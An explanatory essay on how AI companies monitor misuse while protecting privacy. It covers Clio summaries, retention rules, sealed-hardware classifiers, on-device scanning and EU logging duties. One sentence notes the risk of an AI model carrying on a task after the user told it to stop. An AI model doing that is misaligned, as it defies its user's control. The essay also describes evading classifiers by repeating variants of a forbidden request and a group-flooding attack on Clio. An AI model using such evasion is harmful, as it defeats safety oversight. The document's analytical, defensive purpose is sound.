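OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in autumn 2025, let a parent link their account to a teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations. If the software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or phone notification, sharing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. The case for such alerts is strong. ABC News reports that a 14-year-old boy in Florida fatally shot himself in 2024 after discussing suicide with a Character.AI chatbot.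 A warning might have allowed a parent to remove the gun.

An alert can also do harm if the parent is causing the distress. A girl who writes that her father hits her needs someone other than her father to find out. Reddy and colleagues (2002) surveyed 950 girls at family planning clinics in Wisconsin, and 59% said they would give up or delay some sexual health care if the clinic told their parents that they wanted contraceptives. An alert limited to acute danger that leaves out the teenager's words should deter fewer teenagers than that, but some will still use an account their parents don't know about.

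The controls work only if the company knows who is a child, which requires it to learn more about all its users. In January 2026, OpenAI began introducing *age prediction*, software that guesses whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and when it is usually active. Adults whom it mistakes for minors get a more restricted service until they prove their age, for example with a selfie. If 900 million users were adults and the software misjudged 1% of them, nine million people would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

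### What the companies have not counted in public

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission can act against deceptive practices, so it could compare what the companies promise users with what their reviewers read.

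It could also ask for the figures assumed in the calculations above, such as how many conversations employees read each week, how many users they report and how many of those reports concern a real danger. A company can publish these totals without revealing anything about individual users if the groups are large enough. The totals would show whether the company's threshold is so low that police are sent to too many people. Attackers the company missed would be harder to count, because most of them never come to its attention.

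## Overseeing AI use through summaries, short retention and sealed processing

An AI company can learn a lot about misuse without its employees reading individual conversations. Software can read the conversations and show employees only summaries of large groups of them, or a warning that doesn't include the text. This gives users privacy from the company's staff, but makes it harder to stop one dangerous person or to notice when the software has made a mistake.

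### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find out what people do with Claude. In the paper that introduced it, *Clio* (2024), AI models remove identifying details and strict minimum sizes keep small groups out of the results. A later critique, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), sets out the main steps:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and writes short descriptions of it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out names and other identifying details.
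2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. An AI model writes a summary of each group. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another AI model grades each summary for privacy, from 1 (it contains names or places) to 5 (it contains only general details).

The original version also sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with programming and work down to one kind of programming question.

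Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio describes common subjects correctly, though real conversations are messier. The test did not measure how often Clio detects misuse.

In Anthropic's automatic checks, the amount of private information fell with each step until almost none was left. But an AI model did the checking, and it can miss private information that another AI model let through. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attacker who writes fake conversations designed to be grouped with the target's. If 49 of the 50 conversations in a group come from the attacker, the minimum group size doesn't protect the target. In tests with invented medical conversations, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom extracted the medical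 history in 39% of cases. The attacker also has to see the summaries, which mostly stay inside Anthropic, so the danger is greatest when a company publishes them or shares them with outsiders.

### What Clio found and what it misses

Clio is best at finding misuse that many accounts have in common. It helped Anthropic discover a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines. The repeated pattern broke the rules, although no single conversation did. Anthropic removed the accounts, but to do so, someone had to trace the group in Clio's summary back to its members.

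Anthropic also used Clio to find false alarms from its other safety software. That software had flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs, because a CV contains personal information, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat. Correcting such errors also improves privacy, because reviewers then open fewer harmless conversations.

A minimum group size hides a lone user who is planning a shooting. Even misuse by several people can take a long time to appear. If Clio analysed one conversation in 100 and dropped groups of fewer than 50, a new kind of fraud would have to appear in about 5,000 conversations before an analyst saw it. OpenAI could have used Clio to learn that many users were describing gun violence, but not to pick out the Tumbler Ridge attacker in time.

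Later work has varied this approach. In February 2025, Anthropic described a method for monitoring AI models that operate a computer. It summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so that reviewers know where to look. It can lead reviewers to an individual user, so it is more useful for enforcement than Clio but protects that user less. Later that year, OpenAI published a study of ChatGPT use in which software classified about a million conversations and no researcher read them. Researchers at Google developed Urania, which resembles Clio but adds noise to give a differential privacy guarantee. The noise would limit an attack with fake conversations, but it would also remove some detail from the summaries.

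### Why some misuse is visible only over time

A classifier that checks each message without keeping a record can miss an attack spread over many messages. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, sending 300 gives the attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that keeps no record handles each of the 300 requests separately and refuses most of them.

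Other attacks consist of steps that each look innocent. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes questions that look like ordinary research but together may amount to preparation for a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the danger of an AI model itself carrying on with a long task after the user has told it to stop.

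The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. That information need not always include the text. A count of refused requests per account would reveal someone who tries 300 variations in an afternoon. But nobody knows beforehand which details of the innocent-looking questions will matter, so the company has a better reason to keep the text of those.

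### Retention terms for the most capable models

In 2026, Anthropic used this argument to tighten its rules. Some business customers had *zero data retention*, under which the company does not store their prompts or the model's answers. From 9 June, Anthropic no longer allowed this for Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, which it considered a substantial increase in capability. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the same policy applies to later Mythos and Fable models, even when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

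OpenAI chose to keep offering zero retention, but its current terms let it withdraw the offer for particular models and customers. The table compares the two companies' terms for businesses that build on their models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention in general | For approved customers; otherwise up to 30 days by default | For eligible customers on less capable models |
| Most capable models | Still possible, but OpenAI can withdraw it after written notice | At least 30 days by default, with temporary exceptions |
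| Who can read stored text | Depends on the arrangement: nobody unless the law requires it, or staff if software flags a possible violation | A small group of approved reviewers, if software flags possible serious harm or the customer asks |
| Newer alternative | Automated checks on records the customer stores | Automated checks, with records in cloud storage the customer controls |

Anthropic says its reviewers cannot copy or download the text and cannot alter the log that records each time they open it. But a customer such as a hospital may have promised its patients that no outsider will hold their data, even if few people can read it.

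Anthropic has since softened the rule. In September 2026 it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud account. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers can now hold the data themselves, but Anthropic describes a phased rollout. Until the scheme reaches them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

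OpenAI began rolling out its alternative, Private Safety Processing, to customers on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* explains how it works. When a classifier flags an exchange or the system samples it, the software encrypts the exchange and keeps it in the customer's storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps only an index and a reference to the record. Automated checks can look for patterns across records, and OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the text.

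So "zero retention" can still mean that a company using the AI keeps a record for 30 days in its own storage. When employees type questions into their company's AI tool, their employer holds that record. The arrangement protects the firm's secrets from OpenAI, but it may give managers a new record of what their staff ask.

It also relies on the customer to investigate. This works well if someone has stolen the customer's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief, but badly if the customer is planning the attack. OpenAI can still suspend the account based on the alert, but it can't read the evidence unless the customer shares it.

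Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT's consumer plans, and Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations for safety purposes before June. Individuals therefore have less protection than business customers against the companies' staff reading their conversations, although they are more likely to write about their health or marriage.

### A classifier inside sealed hardware

A system that prevents employees from looking at data protects it better than a promise that they won't look. A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. The processor encrypts the memory with keys that never leave the chip, so an administrator who inspects the machine sees only encrypted data.

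WhatsApp uses this technology to summarise people's unread messages with AI. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the process:

1. The phone obtains a credential that proves it is running WhatsApp without revealing whose phone it is.
2. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta.
3. The server's processor signs a report containing a fingerprint of the software it has started. The phone compares this with a public log kept by Cloudflare, an internet company, and sends nothing if the two don't match.
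4. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the sealed machine have.
5. The AI model returns the summary, and the machine keeps no access to the messages after the session.

Classifiers can run inside the sealed system too. Meta hides the amount of data passing to and from them, because an observer might infer a classifier's result from it. Such a classifier could block a harmful answer but could not reveal to Meta who had asked for it. Other designs release a little more information. OpenAI's, for example, releases the category and severity of an alert. The hardware can enforce either choice, so a user has to know what the software inside is allowed to send.

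Sealed hardware is much faster than the cryptographic monitors described earlier, some of which need half a second to check a simple rule. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for running language models in sealed hardware, finds that checking the server's identity adds only a few milliseconds per request if the user's device can reuse a recent check. But users have to trust the chip makers as well as the cryptography.

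### What the security reviewers found

Meta hired two security firms to look for faults before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, including eight of high severity. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that the second firm, NCC Group, found another 21.

One of the high-severity faults was that nothing guaranteed that the signed reports were fresh, so an attacker who had broken into one machine could in principle have reused its old report to make phones trust an impostor. A less serious fault concerned the keys that phones use to hide their identity. If the server gives one person a different key from everybody else, it can recognise that person's requests.

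CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta addressed all of Trail of Bits' findings before the release, though that does not necessarily mean it fixed every fault. The reviews are a good reason to trust this system more than one that no outsider has examined. They are also a reason to be wary of systems without outside review, since one of the world's largest technology companies made eight serious mistakes in a system built for privacy.

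Some weaknesses are in the hardware. Meta acknowledges that AMD, which makes the processors, does not promise protection against certain attacks that infer data from how a program uses the chip. Neither the memory on the Nvidia chips that run the AI model nor the connections between those chips are encrypted. Exploiting this would require rare equipment and access to the machines. The machines are in Meta's data centres, so Meta, the company users most want to keep out, has the best opportunity to do it.

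### Appeals and errors when nobody can see the text

If an AI company suspends a customer because of a sealed classifier's alert, its staff can't check whether the classifier was right. OpenAI responds that customers can investigate alerts in their own records and share the relevant text if they want to appeal. Customers therefore control what they reveal, but one who refuses to share the text, perhaps because it contains patients' records, may lose the service without anyone having looked at the evidence.

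Appeals are also a poor way to measure errors. Suppose the classifier raises 1,000 alerts, customers appeal against 100, and 80 of those alerts turn out to be false. The company knows only that between 8% and 98% of all the alerts were false, because it hasn't examined the other 900. It also learns nothing from appeals about the attacks the classifier missed.

A company could test the classifier on invented conversations, much as engineers test fall detectors on volunteers, though in both cases the staged examples may not resemble real ones. It could also ask some customers to let reviewers read a random sample of alerts. If a random 200 of the 1,000 alerts included 60 false ones, the company could be fairly confident that about 24% to 36% of all the alerts were false. Customers who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, but the estimate would still be far better than one based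 on appeals.

Outside auditors can use a matching fingerprint to prove which program is running, but not that the program is harmless or accurate. Someone still has to inspect the program, and each update needs a new fingerprint and perhaps a new inspection. If the company has to correct a dangerous fault within hours, there may be no time for these steps. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges.

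Staff still see one kind of content, images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. American law requires AI companies to report apparent cases, so OpenAI keeps the flagged images and has people review them, even under zero retention.

### Scanning on a person's own device

The software could also check content before it leaves the user's phone. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to its online storage with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would be able to decrypt information about the matching photos only after about 30 matches, so it would learn nothing about nearly all users from the check. An employee would review the matches before Apple made any report.

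In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other prominent computer security researchers argued that this is still surveillance, however little information leaves the phone. The software searches everybody's private files without any suspicion, on a device that people own and carry everywhere. It also works equally well for any kind of content. Once every phone can search for abuse images, a government can demand that it search for political leaflets, and users can't tell from a list of fingerprints what the phone is searching for.

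Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions. Levy and Robinson (2022), two senior technical officials at British security agencies, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* that on-device scanning can be safe in many situations if independent organisations control the list and outsiders can verify it. Defenders can also point out that scanning on the phone reveals less than scanning every photo on a company's servers, which many services already do.

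These safeguards make it harder to change the list secretly, but they do little against a law that openly requires a change. Apple gave up the plan in December 2022. It later defended the decision with much the same argument its critics had made, warning that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

The objection is much weaker when the result stays with the user. A separate Apple feature blurs nude pictures on a child's phone and offers help without sending the company a report. An AI model could similarly show a crisis line after a check on the phone. Like Europe's closed loop for drivers, this could warn someone but could not summon help.

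Abelson and colleagues' argument also applies in part to sealed servers, where software examines messages from people nobody suspects. But users have chosen to send those messages to an AI service, while a phone holds years of photos and notes that its owner may never have meant to share.

### Records that the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to store more data, even as AI companies compete to store less. Its logging duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI that selects job applicants, assigns tasks based on workers' behaviour, or evaluates their performance. These duties do not cover ordinary conversations with a general-purpose AI model.

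| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider of the system | The system must be able to record relevant events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and, if it is an employer, tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work |

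The duties were due to apply to the uses listed in the act, such as employment, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices a year later. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The six-month minimum conflicts less with data minimisation than it seems to. The French regulator objected when Amazon kept every warehouse worker's scanner data for just 31 days, but the act requires a record of how the AI system behaved, which need not include everything the workers did. Under Article 12, the logs must make it possible, for example, to recognise when the system has become dangerous. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Articles 19 and 26 also allow other periods where EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides for them.

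Suppose an AI system moves a warehouse worker to a harder task. The employer could log the time, the software version, the figures that led to the decision and whether a supervisor approved it, and delete the rest of the scanner data much sooner than the log. The log could refer to "worker 17", with the name in a separate file that few people can open. The employer would still need to keep the name, because a worker who challenges the decision needs to find the entry about it.

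Logs can protect the people they describe. A job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejected has little chance of proving it if the employer kept no records. An employer that uses an outside AI model with zero or 30-day retention has to keep its own, because it can't rely on the AI company to have them. Authorities can also ask the provider for the logs it controls, which lets them investigate a suspicious pattern of decisions without collecting everyone's data in advance.

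The logging articles do not themselves stop managers from using the logs to rank or discipline workers, so workers have to rely on the purpose limitation rule in the General Data Protection Regulation for protection against this.
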